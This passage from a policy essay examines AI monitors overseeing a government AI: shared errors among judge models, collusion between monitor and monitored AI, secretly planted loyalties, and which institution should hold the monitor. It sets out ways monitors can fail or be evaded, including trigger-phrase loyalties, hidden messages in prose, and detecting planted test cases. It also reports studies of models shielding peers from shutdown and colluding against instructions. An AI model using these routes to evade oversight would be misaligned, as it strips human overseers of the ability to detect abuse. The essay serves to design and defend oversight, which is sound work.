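An audit office might accept some shared errors but still avoid using the same model as the tax agency, in case the model judges its own work too leniently. The evidence for such unintended favouritism is mixed, and deliberate leniency is a separate danger. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and favoured other models in its family by about as much. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation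 of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference persists under detailed marking rules and is stronger when a judge recognises its own output.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable sign of judges favouring their own model's text in the data it examined. It also reviews research suggesting that much apparent self-preference is deserved, because strong judges often give correct answers and then rightly mark them as correct. In one cited study that paired answers of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no favouritism by judges towards models from their own family.

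Of these tests, *CAREBench* (2026) is the closest to a monitor's task. AI judges decided whether models' responses to child-safety risks were acceptable. Judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family, even after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. The effect was too small to change the ranking of the models.

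One plausible cause is familiarity. Research cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. In a government log, written reasoning has much more style to judge than tool calls and database queries do. A monitor from the governing AI's own family might therefore find that AI's justification for the forty audits unusually persuasive. This is a modest reason to choose a monitor from another family, and another reason to have the monitor judge the actions before it reads the reasoning.

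### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into the same difficulty with programs written by people. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If the versions fail independently, the combination can be far more reliable than any one of them.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran every version on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily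 tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities shared faults with each other, so a shared teacher or computer lab did not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order.

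Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can still make two programs fail on the same case. They added that NASA researchers had since collected the same kind of data, from programs written much as the critics recommended, and had also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, was in the NASA group. Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of independence, but they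 never concluded that the method was useless. In their own data, groups of three versions failed about 4 times in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 times in 100,000 for single versions.

Programs written by AI show both parts of this result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models. The 48 programs that passed the trial cases produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and over two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

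*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting gave less than 30% of that possible gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

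Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults in their experiment with the interceptor program came from the specification, but Ron and colleagues used the same specification in their own experiment and traced most errors to its hard or ambiguous parts. A monitor's equivalent of a specification is its written standard of authoritarian conduct. If the standard doesn't define "public advocacy", monitors from five developers may all interpret the term in the way that lets the forty audits pass.

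### Where the sameness comes from

Developers train on much of the same public web text, so a common online misconception can enter many models. They may also train a model on another model's outputs (distillation), which can pass on that model's errors. Outsiders can't easily confirm either practice. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An audit office that used one to check the other would rarely have seen them disagree when both were wrong, even though they came from different developers.

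Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause, the later stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. When they put three small models through one form of it, the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that form of training alone does not explain why leading models are so alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places. It lists possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and conventions the human markers never wrote down, but its data could not separate them.

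Monitors can also make the same errors because of the setup they work in. Two monitors that read the same incomplete log will both miss whatever it leaves out, however different the models are.

Government purchasing narrows the choice further. In August 2025 the US government's central purchasing agency signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Pentagon signed with four leading AI companies that year, for up to $200 million each. Congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. The foundation warns that when every branch uses a handful of models, a few companies could influence all of them with slight nudges. An unintended defect would spread the same way.

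Using a rival supplier also does little to keep control separate if both companies depend on the executive for contracts and licences. At a minimum, the monitor's holder needs the right to keep a tested version running when the developer wants to replace it.

### Adding more monitors

The simplest remedy is to hire several monitors from several developers. The benefit can be expressed as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

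effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of judges grows, the number of independent judges they are equivalent to approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them, and never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. Each item asked how one sentence relates to another, and the models' answers were compared with 100 human answers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. People often disagree about these items, so the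 result may exaggerate the problem for clear breaches of law, but it is relevant to hard cases.

A unanimous verdict from a panel of AI monitors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially when it clears an official. Disagreement can be more useful. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An audit office could similarly send disputed cases to a person. At the error rates in the example, though, two monitors would disagree on about 18,000 acceptable actions a day even with a correlation of 0.1, so the office could do this only for a small class of serious actions.

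Human reviewers may be the least likely to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions, but it still supports having human auditors read a random sample of the actions that every monitor passed, since that sample could include harmful actions the monitors all missed.

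However many monitors the holder uses, it should choose them by their measured errors rather than by brand. It could test every candidate and the governing AI's own model on the same staged abuses and ordinary actions, then pick an accurate candidate whose misses overlap least with the governing AI's. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. The test set must stay secret, or developers could train on it.

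### Open and publicly built models

Fisher argues in *Rapid fire governance* that people will never fully trust an AI built behind closed doors, and calls for models with public weights, training data and training processes. Fisher would keep these models less powerful than the leading closed ones so that they could not help build weapons or break into secure systems. A legislature could run such a model itself, freeze the version and invite outsiders to search the training data for anything suspicious. A public laboratory could also choose different training data from the start, though its model would still have to learn law and language from many of the same texts.

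Hossain and colleagues offer some support for mixing open and closed models. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only about 66% of the time, and a weak model can make different errors simply because it makes so many. The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

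Open models may also be easier to fool. Gray Swan's prompt injection attacks, which use hidden instructions, compromised one open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica. An action log contains emails, web pages and files from outsiders, as well as text the operator controls, so a monitor that follows hidden instructions would be a serious liability. An open model might work best as a second monitor that can add flags but cannot cancel those of a stronger one.

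### Several AIs that audit one another

Fisher's cross-check, in which several AIs audit one another, works only if their failures are unrelated. Fisher considers it fortunate that several independent organisations are close to building very capable AI. But having different developers does not show that the AIs' failures would be unrelated.

If three AI auditors each miss 10% of a new model's faults and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of the faults will get past all three. But if half of each auditor's misses are faults that no current AI can detect, about 5% will get past all three, fifty times as many. A fourth AI auditor would hardly lower that figure, because it would miss those faults too.

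Cross-checking with other developers' models is more promising against sabotage than against shared blind spots. If one developer's employee plants a secret loyalty in a model, there is no reason to expect it in other developers' models, so they have at least a chance of finding it. They don't have that advantage when all the models have the same gap in what they learned from the web. A legislature therefore has good reason to use rival developers' models to look for planted loyalties, but for shared blind spots it would do better to pay for human auditors and a more carefully written standard.

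## Whether the monitor and the governing AI could collude

A monitor may also recognise an abuse and fail to report it. If it reads the log of the forty charity audits and raises no flag, the holder can't tell from that alone whether the audits were proper. The fifth premise is that the monitor does not withhold or soften a report to favour the system it watches. To test this premise, the holder has to find out why a flag is missing.

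### Four reasons for a missing flag

The monitor and the governing AI may share a blind spot, so that neither treats the audits as a problem. This is correlated error, not collusion. The monitor may also be lenient towards other AIs in general, or it may have agreed to keep quiet in return for something. Or one person may have given both systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve that person, in which case they need no bargain.

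A holder can partly separate these causes by staging the same abuse several times and changing one detail at a time.

| Cause | Change that should bring the flag back | Change that should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | A clearer written standard, or a monitor that makes different errors | Who acts and who benefits |
| Leniency towards AIs | The log says that a human clerk did it | Which AI did it |
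| Bargain | The log names an AI that the monitor has never dealt with | Who benefits |
| Secret loyalty | The abuse benefits somebody else | Whether the two systems can communicate |

The holder can also ask the monitor, in a separate session, whether the act breaks the standard. A yes would rule out a blind spot, but a no proves little, because a monitor that hid the abuse once could hide it again. A missing flag can also have several causes at once, in which case changing only one thing may not bring it back.

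### Why an inspector keeps quiet

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published 1986) gives the standard economic model of this problem. The model has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. Here the holder is the principal, the monitor is the supervisor, and the governing AI is the agent, with the operator behind it.

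In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and the factory owner can't tell which are faulty. An engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If side deals are impossible, the owner should pay the engineer a flat wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can penalise the worker for faults as if the owner had inspected the parts. But if the worker can secretly pay the engineer, a flat wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse. The worker and the engineer then hide the faults and share the savings, so the owner learns nothing and gains nothing by hiring the engineer.

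Tirole notes that this result is extreme. If the owner later sees something that reflects the true quality, such as customer complaints, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to it, and inspection becomes useful again. The 1986 version also lets the owner pay for evidence, on the assumption that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose a proven fault costs the worker $100, so the worker would give up to $100 to hide it. Secret payments often take the form of favours, which lose some of their value on the way. If a favour that costs the worker $100 is worth $60 to the engineer, the owner must pay more than $60 per proven fault to get honest reports. If the owner also has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden fault, and would then fine the engineer $150, silence is worth only $60 − $30 = $30, and any reward above $30 is enough. In general, the reward r must satisfy

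r > kS − qF

where S is what silence saves the agent, k is the share of a payment's value that reaches the supervisor, q is the chance of discovery and F is the penalty.

A report that could end a minister's career makes S very large, and the holder may be unable to match it with a reward. The holder can still make payment harder (a lower k) or discovery more likely (a higher q). It could also reduce the penalty for the abuse, but that would weaken the deterrent.

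The reward for colluding need not look like a bribe. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency mostly sided with their workers and gave managers little reliable information. Tirole also argues that long relationships help such coalitions last.

A supervisor can also collude by agreeing not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an inspector who misreports a finding from one whom the agent pays to stop monitoring. The second kind of collusion is harder to prove because there is no finding to suppress. With an AI monitor, the holder can check for it fairly easily by having ordinary software record which entries the monitor opened.

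### What could pay an AI

A monitor is rewarded with scores rather than money, and the developer's software uses those scores to adjust the model during training. Once the holder freezes the model and puts it to work, it gets no reward for a correct flag. Tirole's condition therefore applies mostly to training, where graders must give reporting a higher score than staying silent in every kind of case they want reported.

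Poor grading can teach a monitor not to report abuse, even if no one colludes. Suppose a correct flag earns 1 point, a false flag loses 10, and not flagging scores 0. A model that maximises its score will then flag an act only when the probability of abuse is above 10/11, or about 91%. A holder that receives 10,000 false flags a day has good reason to penalise them, but if it sets the penalty too high, it will train the monitor not to flag doubtful cases.

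The governing AI could reward the monitor for staying silent only if the monitor had a goal beyond the case it was reviewing and the governing AI could advance that goal. That might be possible if the governing AI allocated the monitor's computing power or helped rate monitors before the next purchase. The holder can prevent this by keeping both jobs away from the operator. The operator could instead pay people, for example by offering the monitor's developer a large contract, and Tirole's model would then apply literally.

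AI systems can also collude without any payment or agreement. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents tended towards collusive prices even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also push them towards collusion or competition without another AI being able to detect this from the agents' written reasoning. The paper concludes that regulators should certify such agents by their behaviour.

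That conclusion applies to monitors too, but the result applies less well. Each pricing agent sought profit, which high prices directly increased. A monitor gains nothing comparable from a ministry's audits of its own opponents.

### Whether many systems could keep the secret

Many AI safety researchers have assumed that superintelligent systems set to check one another would act as a single agent. The engineer Eric Drexler argued against this in 2022. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement, presents Drexler's six conditions that would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested AI.

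Collusion is harder when there are many participants and any one of them can spoil the plan. Suppose several monitors read the same log, and each has a 20% chance of reporting the plan. If they decide independently, five monitors would all stay silent about 33% of the time, and ten about 11%. Ten copies of one model, however, would probably all report or all stay silent, and Drexler accepts that for some purposes copies should count as a single source.

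Another condition for preventing collusion is that the systems differ in their histories, aims and roles. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a counterargument, though its own case does not depend on it. The counterargument is that systems lose their individual biases and reason more alike as they get better at reasoning, so very capable systems could settle on the same plan whoever built them. Systems that reason alike can still choose differently if they have different aims, but developers cannot yet give a model a precise goal, and a monitor assigned to oppose the governing AI may not have opposing aims.

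Drexler also wants to limit communication. A holder can stop the monitor from writing to the governing AI, but it can't stop the governing AI from writing to the monitor, because the monitor has to read what the governing AI wrote. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research in which language models hid messages for one another in ordinary prose.

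The fifth condition is that each decision stands alone, so that neither system can reward the other later for staying silent now. This conflicts with the holder's need to look for patterns over several weeks. The running totals suggested for a monitor that forgets each record would ease the conflict, but only if ordinary software kept them.

The last condition, that the systems lack shared knowledge of their situation, is the hardest to meet. A legislature would create the monitor by a public law, and both models would probably learn about it from the same news reports.

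Critics also object more broadly that systems much smarter than their overseers could find a strategy nobody foresaw, and could cooperate without shared goals as long as each gains. Drexler replies that the critics are claiming every possible arrangement fails, so one workable arrangement would refute them. The logic is sound, but a legislature needs to know whether the arrangement it can afford is one that works. Drexler's argument gives little reassurance about a single monitor watching a single governing AI, but it is stronger for several dissimilar monitors, any of which can raise a flag. Idowu and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a study of pricing agents, in which having more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion.

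### Models that protect other models

The closest evidence of leniency between AIs comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It tested eight leading models from several developers. All of them acted to protect another AI from shutdown, in some conditions up to 99% of the time. Nobody had told them to do this, and the researchers had only told them about past interactions with the other AI. The models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more.

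*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports several explanations that the researchers suggested. The models may be imitating the human protectiveness in their training data, they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or there may be "something resembling AI solidarity".

Solidarity is the explanation that goes furthest beyond the evidence. Protecting uncooperative peers is hard to explain as a simple exchange of favours, but imitation of human loyalty would explain it as well as solidarity does. A reluctance to do anything irreversible might also produce some of this behaviour. Researchers could test for that by replacing the other AI with an archive that has no backup. The cause matters to a holder because solidarity would presumably extend to any AI, whereas imitated loyalty might fade if the monitor had no history with the governing AI and the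 governing AI was identified only by a number in the log.

The experiment was also about shutdown, not reports of abuse. In the charity case, a flag mainly threatens the deputy minister, and the governing AI might keep working. The two situations are more alike if the holder suspends the governing AI after every serious flag. According to Rogelberg, the researchers warned that AI agents may become reluctant to flag failures in other systems. The 99% figure is a good reason to test a monitor for leniency before relying on it, but it is not an estimate of how often a monitor would cover up an abuse.

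### One loyalty in both systems

A secretly loyal AI appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers executives at leading AI companies most likely to plant such a loyalty, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also do it. An executive who has replaced human researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, until a ministry or an army deployed one.

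In April 2025 Forethought judged that existing models could deceive users only in basic, easily discovered ways. It also thought that secretly giving a prominent model a loyalty would be very difficult because it takes a lot of technical work. It expected both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over AI research. Outside auditors may also have weaker tools than the developer, or too little access to the model, as did the team that failed to find the hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment.

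If one company builds both the governing AI and the monitor, one executive could plant the same loyalty in both. Tirole's condition would then be irrelevant, since the monitor would stay silent without payment. Drexler's limits on communication would not help either, because the two systems would not need to communicate to collude. Testing might also miss the loyalty if the monitor catches other abuses reliably. Suppose a holder tests it on 1,000 staged abuses, of which ten benefit the executive. If it catches 90% of the other 990 and none of the ten, its overall score is 89.1%, while an honest monitor would score about 90%.

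Collusion is harder if different developers build the monitor and the governing AI, and Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This protection is weaker if the monitor's developer trains on outputs from the other company's models or uses those models to write training code, since a loyalty might spread to the monitor that way. It also fails if both companies answer to the same political authority, which could press each of them separately for the same concession.

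### Measures borrowed from human institutions

Idowu and colleagues survey how people fight cartels and corruption, and suggest an AI version of each method. Their survey is conceptual, so it offers methods a holder might try without showing how well they would work.

Separation of duties is the easiest safeguard to justify. The team that trains the agents should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. For a monitor of a governing AI, this means neither the operator nor the AI's developer should be able to adjust what triggers a flag.

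A holder could replace its monitor at unpredictable times, much as regulators rotate inspectors because those who stay too long may adopt the outlook of the industry they inspect. This would disrupt a bargain between the monitor and the governing AI that depends on repeated dealings, but it would remove a planted loyalty only if the replacement did not share it. Each replacement also needs testing from scratch, and one rushed into use could be worse than the model it replaces.

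People provide more good tips when they are rewarded for reporting, for example with a share of the fines. But an AI rewarded for each report may learn to file false ones, so the reward should depend on a human reviewer confirming the report. Reviewers' time is already scarce, and confirming reports uses more of it.

Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. When the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A similar programme for AIs would spare the first system to report a joint deception. Idowu and colleagues see several problems with this. People can copy or reset an AI with almost no effort, which weakens any threat of punishment. Agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the benefit, and an AI that slipped into collusion during training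 may have no internal representation of it to report.

Leniency seems more likely to work on the people involved. An engineer who helped plant a loyalty in an AI could lose their career and might go to prison. Offering immunity to the first person to come forward would give each member of the team a reason to distrust the others.

### How collusion detectors earn high scores

Another approach looks for collusion inside the models, using probes, which are small programs that classify a model's internal activity. Published probes have separated colluding groups of AIs from honest ones almost perfectly, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that these results mostly measure something other than collusion.

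Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 simulated committee meetings in which AI agents discussed a case and voted between two options. In some meetings, certain agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence did not support. Earlier tests had compared agents with such instructions to agents without them, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

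They measured each probe by the chance that it scored a random colluder higher than a random non-colluder, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A published type of probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing. A second published method, which they rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

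Timing can also inflate a score. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the bad option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Reading the discussion before the vote would not have helped much either, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the bad option by then.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe on agents that all had the same instructions and could choose whether to collude. This probe responded to the choice itself rather than to different instructions, but it caught only 45% of collusion attempts when the false alarm rate was 1%. Their main probe did no better than guessing on examples from another study, in which agents had colluded without being told to.

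The most relevant test for secret loyalties used models with a collusive goal trained into their weights and no instructions. The main probe ranked these models against honest ones almost perfectly (0.995), but at its original alarm threshold it raised false alarms in 21% to 28% of honest meetings. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. The test covered ten scenarios, and the models voted openly for the bad option, which a secretly loyal monitor would not need to do.

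A holder that runs its monitor on its own machines could still use a probe to find leads. It should first ask the seller whether the probe can distinguish a model that colludes from one that received the same instructions and refused.

### Staged cases with known answers

Seeding the log with staged abuses can measure a monitor's accuracy. In Tirole's terms, it also raises the chance that someone discovers a hidden fault.

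The most informative staged abuses come in matched sets that differ in who is named or who benefits. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 staged abuses when the log names a human clerk, but only 70 of 100 comparable ones when it names the governing AI. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so the monitor is probably lenient towards the governing AI. To test for loyalty to a particular person, the holder would vary who benefits, including the president, the opposition leader and the heads of both developers. An honest monitor with an independent 10% chance of missing each abuse would miss five in a row only once in 100,000 tries, so five cases per person could expose a monitor that always protects one of them.

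The monitor must be unable to tell planted entries from real ones, or it may behave well only on the tests. It could identify a planted entry by checking the log's security, because the entry will not match the operator's chain of fingerprints. Separate software should therefore verify the log and pass the monitor only the text. The few people who know which entries are planted also need a way to withdraw one before anyone acts on it, without revealing to the monitor that it was planted.

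Seeded tests are best at detecting blind spots and general leniency, which should appear in staged cases as often as in real ones. They are worse at detecting a bargain, since a staged governing AI cannot offer the monitor anything. They are worst at detecting loyalty that only a signal triggers, because a monitor that protects whoever it is loyal to only after a certain phrase appears in the log would pass every test that omits the phrase.

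## Which body should hold the monitor

Staged cases can expose a biased monitor only if someone wants to find the bias. A ministry that benefits when the monitor fails to raise flags has no reason to run the tests or publish the results. The sixth premise is therefore that the monitor's flags reach a body independent of the operator.

Four questions help compare possible holders: who appoints and dismisses the head, who pays, whether the holder can compel the operator to hand over the log, and who gains if the holder stays silent. A body can do well on the first three and still have a reason to stay silent, as a legislature may when the president's party controls it.

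### The executive's conflict of interest

In the United States, the executive branch is the cheapest place to put a monitor because it already has security-cleared staff and testing laboratories. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch would use these resources selectively. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but not for one that favours the executive, because its officials might have asked for that bias.

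Developers are badly placed to refuse such a request. The executive buys their products, grants export licences for the chips they depend on, and enforces antitrust law. Officials may not need to ask, because a company that depends on a regulator learns to anticipate what the regulator wants. As an example of open pressure, the foundation cites the Biden White House, which pushed social media platforms to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

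The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator in its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would test the models that government uses, report to Congress and publish what it could. The foundation suggests that developers might welcome this, since a company pressured to plant a loyalty in its model could truthfully reply that outsiders would detect it.

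That reply is true only if the evaluator is good at finding loyalties, and auditors have often failed to find hidden objectives. Moving the evaluator to Congress also wouldn't make developers less dependent on the executive, so they may hesitate to give Congress their weights and training data. The foundation argues from incentives and gives no example of an executive evaluator overlooking a loyalty to the executive. That incentive is stronger for a monitor, though, because its log contains the officials' own orders.

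### Inspectors general since 2025

Inspectors general are the closest human equivalent of a monitor housed in the operator's branch. They report to both the head of the agency they inspect and Congress. The president may dismiss them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. The White House called them rogue and partisan. Ballotpedia counts two more dismissals during 2025, along with at least five acting inspectors general by February 2026.

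Eight of the 17 fired watchdogs sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, as Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports. She refused to reinstate them because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. Breaking the notice rule may embarrass a president, but the rule did not keep anyone in office.

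The executive also controlled when the council that supports all the inspectors general could spend the money Congress had approved for it. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release the council's funds for the coming year. Collins and Grassley, two Republican senators, protested that the council would have to furlough staff. The budget office then released nearly $4.3 million to cover operations until January 30, 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Official figures in OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund* show that the office later released $3.1 million and put off $22.1 million of the council's $29.5 million until the 2027 fiscal year.

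The offices kept working, and in the 2025 fiscal year they issued nearly 2,000 reports and identified almost $66 billion in potential savings, according to Mondaq's *The Astounding Accomplishments Of The Inspector General Community In 2025*. Some also investigated the heads of their departments. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in the newsletter Executive Functions, describes three cases. The homeland security inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, examined Secretary Kristi Noem's $220 million advertising campaign and told Congress that Noem's team had "systematically obstructed" his office. The labor inspector general investigated allegations of travel fraud and improper grants against the labor secretary. An acting inspector general at the Pentagon sharply criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the use of the messaging app Signal.

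Other inquiries stalled. The Pentagon's next inspector general, confirmed by the Senate, froze a staff proposal to evaluate the targeting of boats suspected of smuggling cocaine. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become political. The inspector general's office at the Justice Department declined to investigate allegedly political firings at the FBI, partly because it lacked resources.

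Executive Functions offers explanations for two of the three successes: the White House may have wanted Noem gone, and leaders of both parties on a Senate committee had asked for the Signal inquiry. It describes the labor case as puzzling. The completed or active investigations mostly concerned one person's misconduct, while the stalled ones concerned military force and political dismissals, which are closer to authoritarian conduct. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and outsiders cannot count investigations that nobody proposed.

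The president's choice of replacements matters too. A 2022 law restricts temporary appointments mostly to people who already work in an inspector general's office. The administration has largely complied, so career officials are temporarily filling many of the vacancies. But the Senate had confirmed at least eight new inspectors general by February 2026, and Ballotpedia found that six of them had been Trump's political appointees. The new inspector general at the health department has described the job as supporting the president's initiatives.

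Cuffari's office has also reviewed AI at the Department of Homeland Security. It found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI systems met the rules, including by documenting tests for effects on privacy and civil rights, according to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026). An inspector general can therefore expose weak controls on AI. Separately, advocacy groups obtained records showing that the immigration enforcement agency ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Reading every decision those tools contribute to would take much more money and technical skill than a review like Cuffari's.

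The White House's 2027 budget request would cut 85 staff and nearly $22 million from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general office, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The cuts include contractors who do digital forensics, data analytics and IT engineering, the skills an office would need to run a monitor. The homeland security secretary must also sign off on the office's twice-yearly reports before Congress gets them.

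A monitor inside the executive could still catch fraud and individual misconduct, but it would be easier to silence than an inspector general. An official could raise its alarm threshold, delay its log feed or install an older version, and no law now requires 30 days' notice for these changes, as one does for removing an inspector general. Unlike a dismissed inspector general, a replaced model cannot sue or testify.

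### What a statute can still protect

Congress might try to protect the head of the body that holds the monitor from dismissal, but the Supreme Court made this harder in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down a law that let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. Similar protections at dozens of agencies are now doubtful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

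The ruling concerns officials who wield executive power, such as the power to make binding rules or sue private parties. A body that only reads logs and informs Congress does neither, so the ruling might not apply to it. But the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and a body that could halt the executive's AI would be harder to defend.

A November 2026 appeals ruling suggests another kind of protection. By law, nobody may remove the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, without an advisory board's approval. Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members, and the administration tried to remove the director without asking the board. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) reports that three judges unanimously blocked the removal, reasoning that the president keeps ultimate control because he can remove board members.

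Congress could require a similar board's approval before anyone dismissed a monitoring office's director or replaced the office's model. The president could still appoint a compliant board, but would need the Senate to confirm its members, which takes time and attracts attention. The protection would be weak if the president's party held the Senate.

### Holders outside the executive

| Holder | Who appoints and dismisses | Who pays | Access to the log | Who gains from silence |
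|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The president does both, usually with Senate consent to the appointment | Congress votes the money, but the White House can delay it | Broad in law, though agencies can obstruct | The president and the agency's head |
| GAO | The president appoints the head for 15 years but cannot dismiss them | Congress | GAO can sue for records | The majority in Congress, if it is the president's party |
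| Congressional committee | The majority party chooses the chair | Congress | Subpoenas, which can be slow to enforce | The same majority |
| Federal court | The president appoints judges with Senate consent, and only impeachment removes them | Congress | Court orders, but only within a case | Judges who want to avoid a clash with the executive |
| Taiwan's Control Yuan | The president nominates members and the legislature confirms them | The legislature | Its own investigative powers | Whoever chose the members |

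GAO does best on the first two tests, but its access is less secure. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force without deciding whether GAO was entitled to them. A monitor needs a continuous feed, so a law would have to settle access before any dispute arose.

A congressional committee can subpoena witnesses and hold public hearings, which GAO cannot do. But its leadership changes with elections, and its chair may owe their position to the president's supporters. The committee would be better as the main recipient of the monitor's flags than as the body that runs it.

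Federal judges are hard to remove, but they act only on cases someone brings. A court that ran the monitor might also have to judge cases that began with its own flags. A more natural role for courts is to settle disputes over access and decide whether a flagged act was lawful.

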